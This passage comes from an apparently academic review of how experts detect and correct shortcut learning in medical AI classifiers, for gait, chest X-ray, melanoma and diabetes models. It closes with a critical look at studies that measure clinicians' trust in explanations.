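A map can also be compared with a statistical analysis, as well as with expert opinion. In *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis*, Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues (2020) also used statistical parametric mapping, which finds the parts of a curve where two groups differ. Their data came from 132 patients with hip, knee or ankle disorders and 62 healthy controls, and the input was six curves of the force between the foot and the floor, in three directions for each leg. They trained three types of classifier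 and computed the attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation.

Statistical parametric mapping calculates a t-value at every point i of the curve:

t(i) = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) ÷ standard error of the difference

With 101 points on a curve, there are many opportunities for a large t-value to arise by chance, so the method sets a stricter threshold than a single test would need. It does not have to be 101 times as strict, because neighbouring points on a smooth curve carry much the same information. Stretches of the curve beyond the threshold count as significantly different. The researchers also converted each t-value into an effect size between 0 and 1, where df is the number of degrees of freedom, which grows with the amount of data:

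r = √(t² ÷ (t² + df))

Points with a larger effect size generally had more relevance. In the version published in 2021, which Slijepčević reprints, the correlation ranged from 0.66 to 0.78 across the four comparisons of patients with controls. The classifiers were therefore mostly using parts of the curves where the groups differed.

The comparison also showed the effect of scaling the input data. When Slijepcevic and colleagues left the forces in their original units, the horizontal forces had almost no relevance, even though the groups differed in them. The vertical force is much larger and dominated the training. After they rescaled all the curves to the same range, the horizontal forces became relevant, while the accuracy barely changed.

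They then retrained the classifiers with the horizontal forces set to zero, to test whether the classifiers needed them. In the 2021 version, accuracy fell by 4.5 to 6.5 percentage points for hip disorders and by 2.1 to 4.2 points for knee disorders, and changed less for ankle disorders. None of the changes was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that the relevant regions contain some redundancy. But all three classifiers got worse at recognising hip disorders, and accuracy varied a lot between test sets, so the experiment could easily have missed a real loss.

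Statistical parametric mapping cannot distinguish a shortcut from a sign of disease, which is an important limitation when it is used as a check. A shortcut works because it, too, differs between the groups. If the patients walk more slowly, the method will mark the effects of slow walking as significant, and a classifier that relies on them will appear statistically justified.

### What the clinicians added

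One clinical expert interpreted the maps for the 2020 version, and two did for the 2021 version. They found the relevant regions largely plausible. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because they do not seem to have written down their expectations first. Also, in the comparison of all patients with controls, almost any expectation would have matched, because the vertical force had high relevance in loading response, mid-stance, terminal stance and pre-swing, which together make up practically the whole time the foot is on the ground.

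The experts' objections were more useful. In the 2021 study, they noticed relevance in parts of the vertical force curve that they did not associate with the specific disorders, and suspected that the classifiers had picked up differences in walking speed. The patients with knee disorders did walk about 15% more slowly than the controls, so the researchers trained a network again on a smaller set of people in which the speeds no longer differed significantly, and compared the maps.

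Most of the relevant regions stayed the same, but relevance almost disappeared for the vertical force on the unaffected leg after the first part of stance. Slijepčević concludes that the original network had learned some speed-related bias, but less than the experts had assumed. The matching left some difference in speed (p = 0.068, in a smaller sample), so the comparison may underestimate the effect of speed.

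The experts contributed a specific hypothesis that statistical parametric mapping alone would not have suggested. The researchers tested it and found it partly right.

### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

The shortcuts were much more serious in a study of networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published systems. Their 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and the 112,120 X-rays of patients without it came from a single American hospital. Any visible difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

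The networks did very well on held-out X-rays from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Attribution maps helped to explain the drop: they sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the letters that mark left and right, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these other features to look for COVID-19.

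The highlighted markers alone were only a reason for suspicion, so DeGrave and colleagues then changed the suspected features directly. They swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. A marker typical of the COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and a marker typical of the other images lowered them. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size, which had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top edge of an X-ray also raised the predicted odds.

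The researchers considered other explanations for the poor results in Valencia. Simpler models had the same problem. The networks also did poorly when tested only on positive cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so the cause was not just that some infected patients had normal-looking lungs.

Testing in another hospital did not reveal every shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets, and the difference in how patients were positioned also carried over. A network that used these cues would keep some of its performance in Valencia without detecting any disease. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19.

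### A plausible map with a bad reason behind it

The left-right markers were easy to spot because they lie outside the lungs. When a shortcut lies in the same place as the disease, the attribution map can look exactly as the expert hoped, because it shows where the relevant information was but not which property of that region the network used.

The map's level of detail also matters. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* examined cases that a network had correctly identified as COVID-19. The Grad-CAM maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, especially the lower lungs. A finer-resolution method highlighted similar regions, but also wires, tubes and annotations, which the network may have used as shortcuts. A radiologist who saw only the coarser Grad-CAM maps could have missed them.

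*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* warns that confirmation bias can make people overestimate a model when they look at such maps. An expert who sees a tumour highlighted may assume the network used the same tumour features she would.

A developer can find out which property matters by changing one at a time and keeping the rest of the image as similar as possible, which is fairly easy for a gait curve. If the ankle is relevant, the developer can shift the whole ankle curve by a few degrees, delay its peak, or smooth out small irregularities. The label should change with the shift, because the ankle angle defines the pattern. If it changes with the smoothing instead, the network may be relying on measurement noise.

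Auditing an image classifier takes more elaborate software. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used image-generating networks to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless spots that resemble it. Two of the classifiers were smartphone apps for consumers. Attribution maps suit this task poorly because colour, texture and pigment pattern occupy the same patch of skin. Su-In Lee, who co-led the work, explained in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that such maps are often good enough for other tasks but cannot separate overlapping features like these.

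For each photograph, the software produced two altered versions, one that the classifier labelled benign and one that it labelled malignant. Comparing these versions with each other, rather than with the original, reduces the risk of mistaking a side effect of the software for a feature the classifier uses. The researchers also modified the software so that it changed only features that affected the classifier's output.

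Two dermatologists then examined the pairs independently, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They chose the image that looked more like melanoma, then recorded every feature that differed. Over thousands of images, this showed which features tended to push each classifier towards one answer or the other.

All five classifiers relied partly on features that dermatologists use. Darker pigment was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always made a melanoma prediction more likely. But the pinkness of the surrounding skin and hair also influenced at least one classifier. According to the Allen School, one responded to darker images and cooler colours, which depend on the lighting and the camera. An attribution map could have highlighted the skin in all these cases without distinguishing pigment from lighting.

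The method has its own limitations. The dermatologists could only record differences they could see, so they might have missed a subtle change with a large effect. The researchers also excluded pairs that had visible faults or didn't have the intended effect on the classifier. DeGrave and colleagues point out that how often a feature differed is only a rough guide to how strongly it affected the predictions. The published version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), presents the approach as a general framework for auditing medical classifiers.

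### Causal checks

Knowing which property a classifier uses does not explain why that property is associated with the disease. In *Visual Analytics for Causal Reasoning from Real-World Health Data*, Wang, Borland and Gotz (2025) propose that visual analytics should act as a "causal auditor" for clinical AI and offer "causal sanity checks", instead of only displaying the features a model used.

They illustrate the problem with real data on two treatments for kidney stones:

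| Stone size | Success with treatment A | Success with treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 93% (81 of 87) | 87% (234 of 270) |
| Large | 73% (192 of 263) | 69% (55 of 80) |
| All | 78% (273 of 350) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Treatment A did better for both small and large stones, but treatment B looks better overall because most patients who received treatment A had large stones, which are harder to treat. A bar chart of the overall rates would mislead a doctor, and so would a model trained on the same data without stone sizes.

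A gait display could offer a similar check by letting the clinician split patients by walking speed. If true equinus and jump gait differ at the hip within both the slow and the fast group, speed is less likely to explain the difference. The matched experiment on knee disorders applied the same idea to a whole network.

The word "causal" needs care with diagnostic classifiers because the features are usually effects of the disease. A bent knee, for example, can be a result of cerebral palsy but not its cause. The clinician needs to know whether the disease produced the feature or whether something else, such as the choice of hospital, links the feature to the label. Even a feature that the disease produced can be a poor basis for diagnosis. A knee disorder can slow someone's walking, but people also walk slowly for many other reasons.

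Wang and colleagues describe a direction for research and have not tested such an auditor. They note that patient records can contain thousands of variables, too many for a clinician to try one by one. They also note that a chart that leaves out a hidden difference between patients can suggest a false cause. A display can split patients by walking speed only if the laboratory recorded it, and someone still has to suspect that speed matters.

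## Tracing a disagreement to the training data and correcting it

When a gait specialist suspects that a classifier has learned to recognise slow walking, she can look for the cause in the training data. The children with one gait pattern may have walked more slowly than the rest, or somebody may have mislabelled a few children. Some displays help her find such problems, and some systems also let her correct the data or the model. Correcting problems is riskier than finding them, because an expert's mistake then becomes part of the classifier.

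### Averages, spreads and distributions

The most familiar view of the training data is a group's average curve with a band around it, as in gaitXplorer's group comparison. A z-score puts the same comparison into a number, just as the ankle and knee scores in the labelling rule compare a leg with unimpaired children:

z = (x − μ) ÷ σ

Here x is the patient's value, μ is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation. In an invented example, a child's ankle bends 2° upwards in mid-stance. In legs labelled true equinus, the ankle points 8° downwards on average, with a standard deviation of 5°. The z-score is (2 − (−8)) ÷ 5 = 2. If the group's values follow a normal distribution, only about 5% of its legs lie that far from the average, so the specialist has a reason to question a label of true equinus.

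Wrong labels distort this comparison. Suppose the group consists of nine legs with those figures and one mislabelled leg with crouch gait, whose ankle bends 14° upwards. The average becomes −5.8° and the standard deviation 8.4°, so the child's z-score falls to 0.9 and an unusual leg looks typical. A display should therefore also show the individual curves behind an average, where the mislabelled leg would stand out.

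A distribution shows how many patients have each value of a variable, which exposes errors that an average hides. For example, a public diabetes dataset used in several steering experiments has many zeros. A blood pressure of zero in a living patient means that nobody recorded it, but zero pregnancies is an ordinary value. A clinician can tell these apart at once, while software that treats every zero as an error would discard women who have never been pregnant.

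Plotting the distribution separately for each class can also reveal a possible shortcut. If most of the slow walkers have true equinus, a classifier could have used speed to identify it. Checking whether it did requires a further test, such as matching the classes on speed.

Some displays condense such checks into a data-quality score. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), a system for improving a diabetes model, gives equal weight to problems such as outliers, duplicate records, correlated features and class imbalance, and counts a score above 80 as good. With six problems each scored out of 100, a dataset could fail one check completely, pass the other five perfectly and still get 83. The listed problems also don't include shortcuts, so a set of X-rays could get an excellent score even if nearly every patient with a collapsed lung has a chest drain.

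### Which training cases affected a prediction

Averages and distributions describe the data without showing which cases influenced a particular prediction. The direct way to find out is to remove one training case, retrain the classifier and see how the prediction changes. For gaitXplorer's 355 legs, that would mean training the network 355 more times. An influence function estimates the answer without retraining:

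change in prediction ≈ (1/n) × gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

There are n training cases. The vector g describes how the prediction changes with each of the model's weights, and gᵢ describes how the error on training case i changes with them. H describes the curvature of the average training error, which accounts for how strongly the other cases constrain the weights.

Suppose a model has one weight and predicts the average of its ten training values, which is 4, and one of those values is 14. With half the squared difference as the error, H is 1, g is 1 and gᵢ is 4 − 14 = −10, so the estimated change in the prediction from removing the 14 is −1. Actually removing it lowers the average from 4 to 2.89, a change of −1.11.

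The estimate is less reliable for a neural network because it assumes that training has reached the bottom of a smooth, bowl-shaped error curve. Developers can check the estimate by retraining the network without the few cases it ranks highest. A specialist could then examine those cases for wrong labels or misplaced markers.

Influence functions are much better at finding a few bad records than a widespread shortcut. If the records of 100 slow-walking children all reinforce the same shortcut, removing any one of them barely changes the prediction, even though the group as a whole influences it a great deal. High influence doesn't prove that a record is wrong, since a correctly labelled child with a rare gait may be the only such case in the training data.

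### Looking up similar patients

A clinician can also ask which past patients resemble the current one. *Human-Centered Tools for Coping with Imperfect Algorithms During Medical Decision-Making* (Cai, Reif and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system for this, Google's SMILY (Similar Medical Images Like Yours). A pathologist submits an image of tissue, and SMILY finds similar images from diagnosed patients. It uses a neural network to convert each image into 128 numbers, which serve as coordinates, and picks the images whose coordinates are closest to those of the submitted image.

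Pathologists often care about one feature of an image and want to ignore the rest. SMILY therefore lets them crop the image to one gland, select useful results and ask for more like them, or move a slider for a concept such as fused glands, which help to distinguish two grades of prostate cancer. To make a slider, the researchers trained a simple classifier on images with and without the concept and took from it the direction v in which the concept increases. Moving the slider by s changes the search coordinates q as follows:

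new q = q + s × v

About 20 labelled examples were enough to find a direction close to the one from the full set. Pathologists who did not know which results came from a slider rated the presence of the chosen concept at 5.4 out of 7 with the slider and 2.6 without it. The fused-glands slider sometimes returned harmless tissue that only looked similar.

Twelve pathologists then examined six prostate images on which earlier pathologists had disagreed. Each used SMILY for three images and a plain list of similar images for the other three. They rated SMILY's results as more useful (4.7 against 3.7 out of 7), reported slightly less effort, and gave it higher scores on two parts of a trust questionnaire. Diagnostic accuracy did not differ significantly, but there were only 36 diagnoses per interface, too few to rule out a worthwhile improvement or a harmful decline. Cai and colleagues say that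 detecting subtle differences would take a full clinical trial.

They also warn of confirmation bias. Some pathologists became more confident as each refinement produced more images with the diagnosis they had in mind, even though they had steered the search toward it themselves. One worried about putting too much of their own interpretation into the search and getting it back as an answer.

SMILY searches past cases to help with a diagnosis. To help explain a classifier, it would have to search that classifier's training data and measure similarity with the classifier's own internal representation instead of a general-purpose network. A radiologist might then notice that the closest matches to a chest X-ray all have a drain, while their lungs look quite different.

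### Three dashboards for correcting a diabetes model

Bhattacharya and colleagues tested which kinds of explanation help healthcare workers improve a model by editing its training data. Their model, a random forest, predicted diabetes from eight variables and classified 80% of the test patients correctly. The data came from 768 women of the Pima, a Native American people.

They built three dashboards:

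- **Data-centric:** notable facts about the training data, the distribution of each variable, and the data-quality score.
- **Model-centric:** SHAP values for the importance of each variable, and simple rules that approximated the model's decisions.
- **Hybrid:** everything from the other two.

Participants could edit the training data by hand, excluding a variable or setting limits on its values. They could also accept automated corrections, such as removing outliers or generating artificial patients to balance the classes. After each change, the software retrained the model and displayed the new accuracy and explanations.

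In the main experiment, 70 people with experience of diabetes care, including nurses, paramedics and trainees, each used one dashboard. They had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy as far as they could and had to finish on their best configuration.

| Dashboard | Participants who raised the accuracy | Manual attempts that beat the original model | Automated attempts that beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
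| Data-centric | 59% | 64% | 43% |
| Model-centric | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Hybrid | 89% | 75% | 59% |

Participants who used the hybrid dashboard were significantly more accurate than those in either other group. The difference between the data-centric and model-centric groups was not significant. The published figures for those two groups are inconsistent. 59.25% corresponds to 16 of 27 people and 40% to 10 of 25, but the paper lists 25 people in the data-centric group and 27 in the model-centric group. Either the group sizes or the percentages were probably swapped.

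Uneven dropout might explain part of the hybrid dashboard's advantage. The researchers recruited 92 people, assigned them to dashboards at random and excluded 22 who left questions or tasks unfinished. The hybrid group ended with 18 people. If the groups began with about 31 people each, the hybrid group lost about 13, while the others lost between four and six each. Hybrid participants also reported a significantly higher workload, so those who finished may have been unusually capable or motivated.

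The dashboards did not differ significantly in participants' scores on questions about how the system worked (p = 0.67), their perceived understanding of it (p = 0.85) or their trust (p = 0.85). Yet *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023) describes the hybrid dashboard as the most effective for fostering trust and improving understanding. The tests support calling it the most effective only for model accuracy. The groups were also too small to establish that the dashboards were equivalent, and the experiment had no group without explanations.

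Interviews with another 30 healthcare workers, ten for each dashboard, help explain the accuracy results. Sixteen found that the model-centric explanations were insufficient on their own or gave them no way to act. A list of important variables did not show which records were faulty. One participant who had raised the accuracy still said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher." Fourteen said seeing the training data helped them understand what their changes had done. Most of those who used the model-centric dashboard worried that incorrect edits would make the predictions worse, and some participants wanted colleagues to approve changes first.

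### Editing by hand or accepting automated corrections

Everyone in that experiment could use both methods of editing. *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2025) compared the methods by assigning 37 healthcare workers to manual editing and 37 to automated corrections. All 74 saw both data-centric and model-centric explanations of a diabetes model and had ten minutes to improve it.

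Accuracy rose above its starting value for 84% of the manual group and 67% of the automated group, and the manual group's final accuracy was significantly higher. The manual group needed more clicks, but the groups did not differ significantly in how often they retrained the model.

Neither group's trust changed significantly, and the change did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.90). Trust was also not significantly correlated with the accuracy people achieved. The manual group answered significantly more questions about the system correctly after the task than before, while the automated group's improvement was not significant. The two groups' improvements did not differ significantly, however (p = 0.68), so these results do not show that manual editing teaches people more.

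*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) presents the three studies, which had 174 participants in total, as evidence of better collaboration between people and AI. The participants edited data, answered questionnaires and gave interviews, but none of the studies measured whether they made better decisions about patients.

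### Whether the accuracy gains are real

The accuracy gains would be misleading if participants had removed difficult patients from the test data as well as the training data. In an invented example, a model correctly classifies 70 of 80 younger test patients but only 10 of 20 older ones, for an overall accuracy of 80%. If a participant sets an age limit that excludes the older patients, and the software also applies it to the test data, accuracy rises to 87.5% (70 of 80) even if the model has not changed. The model would still misclassify half of the older patients who come to the clinic.

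The *EXMOS* dashboards showed accuracy on test patients, but Bhattacharya and colleagues do not say in the main text whether participants' filters applied to those patients. In the main text of the 2025 paper, they do not say whether they measured accuracy on training or test patients. Judging by the published descriptions, removing difficult patients could therefore have produced some or all of the gains. It could also have favoured manual editing, which lets people set limits on any variable.

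Keeping the test patients fixed would not solve the whole problem, because participants saw the accuracy after every attempt and could keep trying. The model has two classes, so whenever a retrained version gives a patient a different answer, one version is right and the other is wrong. Suppose retraining changes the answers for ten test patients by chance. There is a 38% chance that more than five of the changes are improvements, which would raise the accuracy. Someone who makes five independent attempts has a 91% chance of seeing the accuracy rise at least once.

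The real attempts in the 2025 study did better than this, with average success rates of 71% for manual editing and 51% for automated corrections, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. These rates still call for some caution, because a participant who found one good configuration could keep adjusting it and record several more successes.

A more convincing experiment would set aside a group of patients that participants could not remove, hide the model's accuracy on that group until the end, and report it separately for the kinds of patient that participants had excluded from training. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that expert edits can introduce bias or overfitting unless AI specialists rigorously validate them.

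Accuracy can be the wrong thing to aim for even when it is measured perfectly. Removing a shortcut should lower accuracy on test patients for whom the shortcut still works. A clinician who correctly excluded a misleading variable could see the displayed accuracy fall, conclude that she had made a mistake, and put the variable back.

### A store of clinicians' knowledge

Clinicians can also record what they know in a form that the software uses for later patients. Several of gaitXplorer's developers had earlier built such a system, which *KAVAGait* (Wagner, Slijepcevic and colleagues, 2017) describes. The system calculates 16 measures, such as step length and step time, from force-plate recordings. Its knowledge store groups past patients into categories, such as normal gait or a gait problem associated with the knee, and holds a typical range for each measure in each category.

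For a new patient, a row of small rectangles shows which measures lie inside each category's ranges. A clinician can change a range by hand, for example when an outlier has stretched it. An orange triangle then marks the category as edited. The clinician can also add the new patient to a category, which updates that category's ranges.

A bar beside each category shows how well the patient matches it. Wagner and colleagues calculate its width as

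c = Σᵢ σᵢ ÷ max((μᵢ − xᵢ)², ε)

The sum runs over the 16 measures. The patient's value is xᵢ, the category's average and standard deviation are μᵢ and σᵢ, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The published formula does not include the ranges, so correcting a range by hand would change the rectangles but not the bar.

The published formula also depends on the units of measurement. Suppose a category has an average step length of 0.60 metres with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the patient's step length is 0.50 metres. Step length then contributes 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5 to the match. In centimetres, it contributes 5 ÷ 100 = 0.05. Unless the software standardises the measures first, changing the units could change which category matches best. Replacing σᵢ with σᵢ² would remove the dependence on units, making each term equal to 1 ÷ z². A measure that fell almost exactly on the average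 could still outweigh the other 15.

Six gait specialists tried the system and gave it an average usability score of 80 out of 100. A leading Austrian expert later used it to examine four new records and agreed with its matches. That version contained data from 489 people with normal gait and 50 patients in each of four other categories. Wagner and colleagues did not measure how often the best match was the correct category in a larger set of patients.

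They point out that an imbalance of sex, age or body size within a category may bias the matching. Clinicians can filter the stored patients by these characteristics, but filtering 50 patients by both sex and age may leave only a few. Errors could also compound. If a clinician accepts a wrong match and adds the patient to that category, the category's average moves towards that patient, and similar patients will then match the category more closely. Storing only diagnoses that clinicians made before seeing the match would reduce this risk.

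### Training a network to ignore a feature

An expert who has identified a shortcut may want the network to stop using it, even though it remains in the data. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, did this for a network that detected a fungal disease in sugar beet leaves from images that recorded many wavelengths of light. The network classified 99% of the test images correctly, but Grad-CAM maps showed that it identified the diseased samples from the agar, the nutrient gel under the pieces of leaf, which reflected light differently in healthy and diseased samples.

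A plant scientist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis. The researchers marked it in every training image and retrained the network to minimise

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ cₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ × ∂/∂hₙⱼ Σₖ cₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term penalises wrong answers. For image n, yₙₖ is 1 if class k is correct and 0 otherwise, ŷₙₖ is the probability the network gives that class, and cₖ compensates for unequal class sizes. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights θᵢ.

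The middle term applies the expert's correction. Aₙⱼ is 1 at positions she has ruled out and 0 elsewhere, and hₙⱼ is the activity at position j in the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses. The derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to that activity. If the derivative is 3 at a background position she has ruled out and 4 at a leaf position she has not, the background adds 9λ₁ to the loss and the leaf adds nothing. Training therefore pushes the network to be less sensitive to the background, and λ₁ controls how strongly.

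The researchers had no test images without the suspicious gel, so they also made versions in which an average value replaced the background.

| Test images | Accuracy before correction | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average of whole images | 50% | 82% |

The corrected network did worse on the original images because it could no longer benefit fully from the gel, but it did better once the gel gave no information about the disease. After the correction, the maps highlighted the leaf tissue, including the spots that the fungus causes. The method worked only partly on ordinary colour photographs, where the network still used some of the background whatever settings the researchers tried.

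The penalty requires a model with usable derivatives, which excludes random forests. For models without them, Schramowski and colleagues add counterexamples to the training data, which are copies of a case with the same label but random values in the part that the expert has ruled out. They tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade revealed the class in the training data but was random in the test data. Accuracy on the test pictures was 48% without correction, 82% with one counterexample per training picture and 85% with three.

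The penalty can act only on positions the layer can distinguish. In gaitXplorer's network, some positions straddle two curves, so ruling out the end of one curve could also suppress the beginning of the next. If the attribution method is unfaithful, the expert may also spend time correcting a fault the classifier does not have.

*Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025) describes a classifier that experts can correct. It compares medical images with a collection of examples of clinical concepts. The highest point of its similarity map fell inside the correct region 60.9% of the time, and 79.5% after the collection was refined. The original version classified images better, which may mean that some of its accuracy came from shortcuts. Users can also correct the system on new X-rays when the probabilities of its two most likely answers differ by less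 than 0.3. In a test on tuberculosis, corrections from one medical student and one person without medical training both improved its results, and the student's helped more.

### When the expert is wrong

All these methods depend on the expert being right. Schramowski and colleagues state this assumption and note that even scientific experts do not always know the reasons for a prediction. Experts can also disagree about which variables matter. In the *EXMOS* interviews, one participant said that some doctors who specialise in hormones might consider insulin important for predicting diabetes, while nurses do not. Whether the model used insulin could then depend on who edited the data.

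The complaints about gaitXplorer show how acting on a reasonable expectation could damage a classifier. If the developers had responded by penalising all relevance outside the ankle for legs with true equinus, they would have made the network rely less on the knee, the only joint that separates true equinus from jump gait under the labelling rule.

The maps would still have looked better to the clinicians, because the developers had trained the network to produce them. After such a correction, a plausible map is no longer independent evidence that the classifier works properly.

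Some *EXMOS* participants suggested having a group of colleagues approve edits, which would catch one person's careless edit but not a mistaken belief that the whole profession shares. Bhattacharya and colleagues also recommend keeping a history of changes so that users can restore an earlier version. Developers can choose between the two versions by testing both on patients from other hospitals, where the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the diagnosis. If the expert was right, the corrected classifier should do better there. If it does worse, she may have ruled out a real sign of the disease.

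## Measuring whether clinicians' trust changes

A clinician who discovers that a classifier relies on a shortcut should trust it less, then trust it more once the developers remove the shortcut. Few studies measure these changes. Most test only whether explanations increase clinicians' trust in a classifier, and the result depends partly on how the researchers measure trust.

### Questionnaires, ratings and interviews

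Jian, Bisantz and Drury published one of the best-known trust questionnaires in 2000. People rate twelve statements about a system from 1 to 7. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Researchers usually reverse the unfavourable ratings and average all twelve. One of the statements is "I am familiar with the system", so a clinician's score can rise because she has used the system for a week. The average also measures trust in the system as a whole, so it cannot show that she trusts a gait classifier on crouch gait but not on true equinus.

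Researchers can ask for a trust rating after every case. The ratings show which predictions clinicians trust, but they may reflect little more than whether the clinician agrees with the label.

Other studies ask clinicians whether they would use the system in their own work. This is close to what a hospital wants to know, but the answer is hypothetical and reflects convenience as well as trust. A radiologist might want a tool that saves time even if she plans to double-check everything it reports.

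Interviews can reveal why someone trusts or distrusts a system, but they cannot measure how much that trust changes. People may also hold back criticism out of politeness if the interviewer helped build the system.

Some studies measure trust only indirectly. In their review, Rosenbacke and colleagues describe work by Cabitza and colleagues that used 13 radiologists' confidence in their readings as a marker of trust. But a radiologist can also be confident because she is sure the AI is wrong. The ten studies in the review all measured trust as a reasoned judgement of the system's clarity and competence, and only two also considered emotional trust, which comes from feelings and past experience.

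Self-reports can also be inaccurate. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood an AI system's output.

### What a fair comparison needs

In a survey of pathologists by Evans and colleagues, summarised by Rosenbacke and colleagues, 70% agreed that the explanations had increased their trust and about 10% disagreed. These answers are the pathologists' impressions of a change, not a measurement of it, and the impressions may be wrong.

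A before-and-after study measures trust twice with the same instrument, but trust may also change because people get used to the system. A control group that sees the same predictions twice without explanations can account for this:

effect of explanations = (after − before) with explanations − (after − before) without them

Suppose trust rises from 6.0 to 6.8 in the group that gets explanations and from 6.0 to 6.5 in the control group. The explanations then account for 0.3 points of the 0.8-point rise. Both groups must see the same cases and AI labels. Otherwise, the labels could cause the difference. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group starts out more enthusiastic about AI.

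If individual changes in trust have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average change extends about 1.1 points on each side with ten clinicians, and about 0.3 points with 116. A study of ten clinicians could therefore easily miss an average change of half a point.

Researchers should also report trust separately for correct and incorrect predictions. If explanations raise trust by one point for both, clinicians have become more trusting but no better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

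### Two reviews

Ud Din and colleagues searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies of medical imaging in which health professionals evaluated explanations. They sorted the results by outcome and, for each outcome, counted only the studies that had explicitly measured it.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 (76%) | 6 (18%) | 0 | 2 (6%) |
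| Trust | 33 | 24 (73%) | 7 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 1 (3%) |
| Decisions and accuracy | 34 | 23 (68%) | 6 (18%) | 4 (12%) | 1 (3%) |
| Clinical usefulness | 22 | 20 (91%) | 2 (9%) | 0 | 0 |
| Preference | 18 | 14 (78%) | 3 (17%) | 0 | 1 (6%) |
| Safety | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 2 (33%) |

Safety here means preventing over-reliance. The results for safety are much weaker than those for trust, and only six studies measured it explicitly. Explanations may therefore make clinicians more trusting without protecting them from the AI's mistakes. Unlike in the other rows, "positive" in the preference row mostly means that clinicians clearly preferred one explanation to another, not that the explanations helped.

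The count of 24 positive results for trust gives a study of five people the same weight as a study of 50. The median study had ten clinicians. Ud Din and colleagues rated 31 studies (about 60%) as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low, but these add up to 52, so one of the counts must be wrong. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk.

The studies with a low risk of bias give less support to the idea that explanations increase trust. The largest, by Mertes and colleagues, randomly assigned 118 people to see counterfactual images or one of two kinds of attribution map. The counterfactual images produced more trust than either kind of map, but the participants were not medical experts. Nobody saw the predictions without an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations increase trust. Karagoz and colleagues surveyed 97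 clinicians, who gave Grad-CAM maps high ratings for trust, but a survey cannot show that the maps increased their trust. Rezaeian and colleagues gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions and found no significant effect on trust.

Trust decreased only among ten radiologists who looked at attribution maps for prostate MRI. They complained that the maps marked the wrong places. If the maps were inaccurate, this loss of trust was sensible.

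The earlier review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, whose search ended in March 2023, was less favourable. Trust increased in five of its ten studies, varied with the type of explanation in two, and was unaffected in three. Some of the five increases are doubtful. Martínez-Agüero and colleagues did not clearly report how many clinicians took part or how they measured trust. Liu and colleagues surveyed 295 physicians and found that those who considered an AI system's results more explainable were more inclined to trust it. This could simply mean that people who like AI rate it highly on everything. By contrast, Gaube and colleagues showed X-rays with and without annotations to 223 doctors and found little or no effect on trust.

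The share of positive results rose from half in the earlier review to nearly three quarters in the later one, but the rise doesn't show that explanations have improved. The 2024 review included tables of patient data as well as images, and required practising clinicians. At least one positive study, by Kumar and colleagues, appears in both. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to establish how much trust would be appropriate.

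### A 17.5% rise in trust

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the larger experiments on clinicians' trust. The classifier looks for features on a dermatologist-approved list, such as black dots at the edge of a mole, and diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two melanoma features. Its explanation names the features and outlines them. The researchers trained the classifier to focus on regions that dermatologists had marked, so its explanations should look familiar to dermatologists.

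The 116 participants, nearly all of them dermatologists or dermatologists in training, each judged the same 15 images in three phases at least two weeks apart:

1. They diagnosed the images without AI.
2. They saw the AI's diagnosis and rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.
3. They saw the diagnosis with its explanation and rated their trust again.

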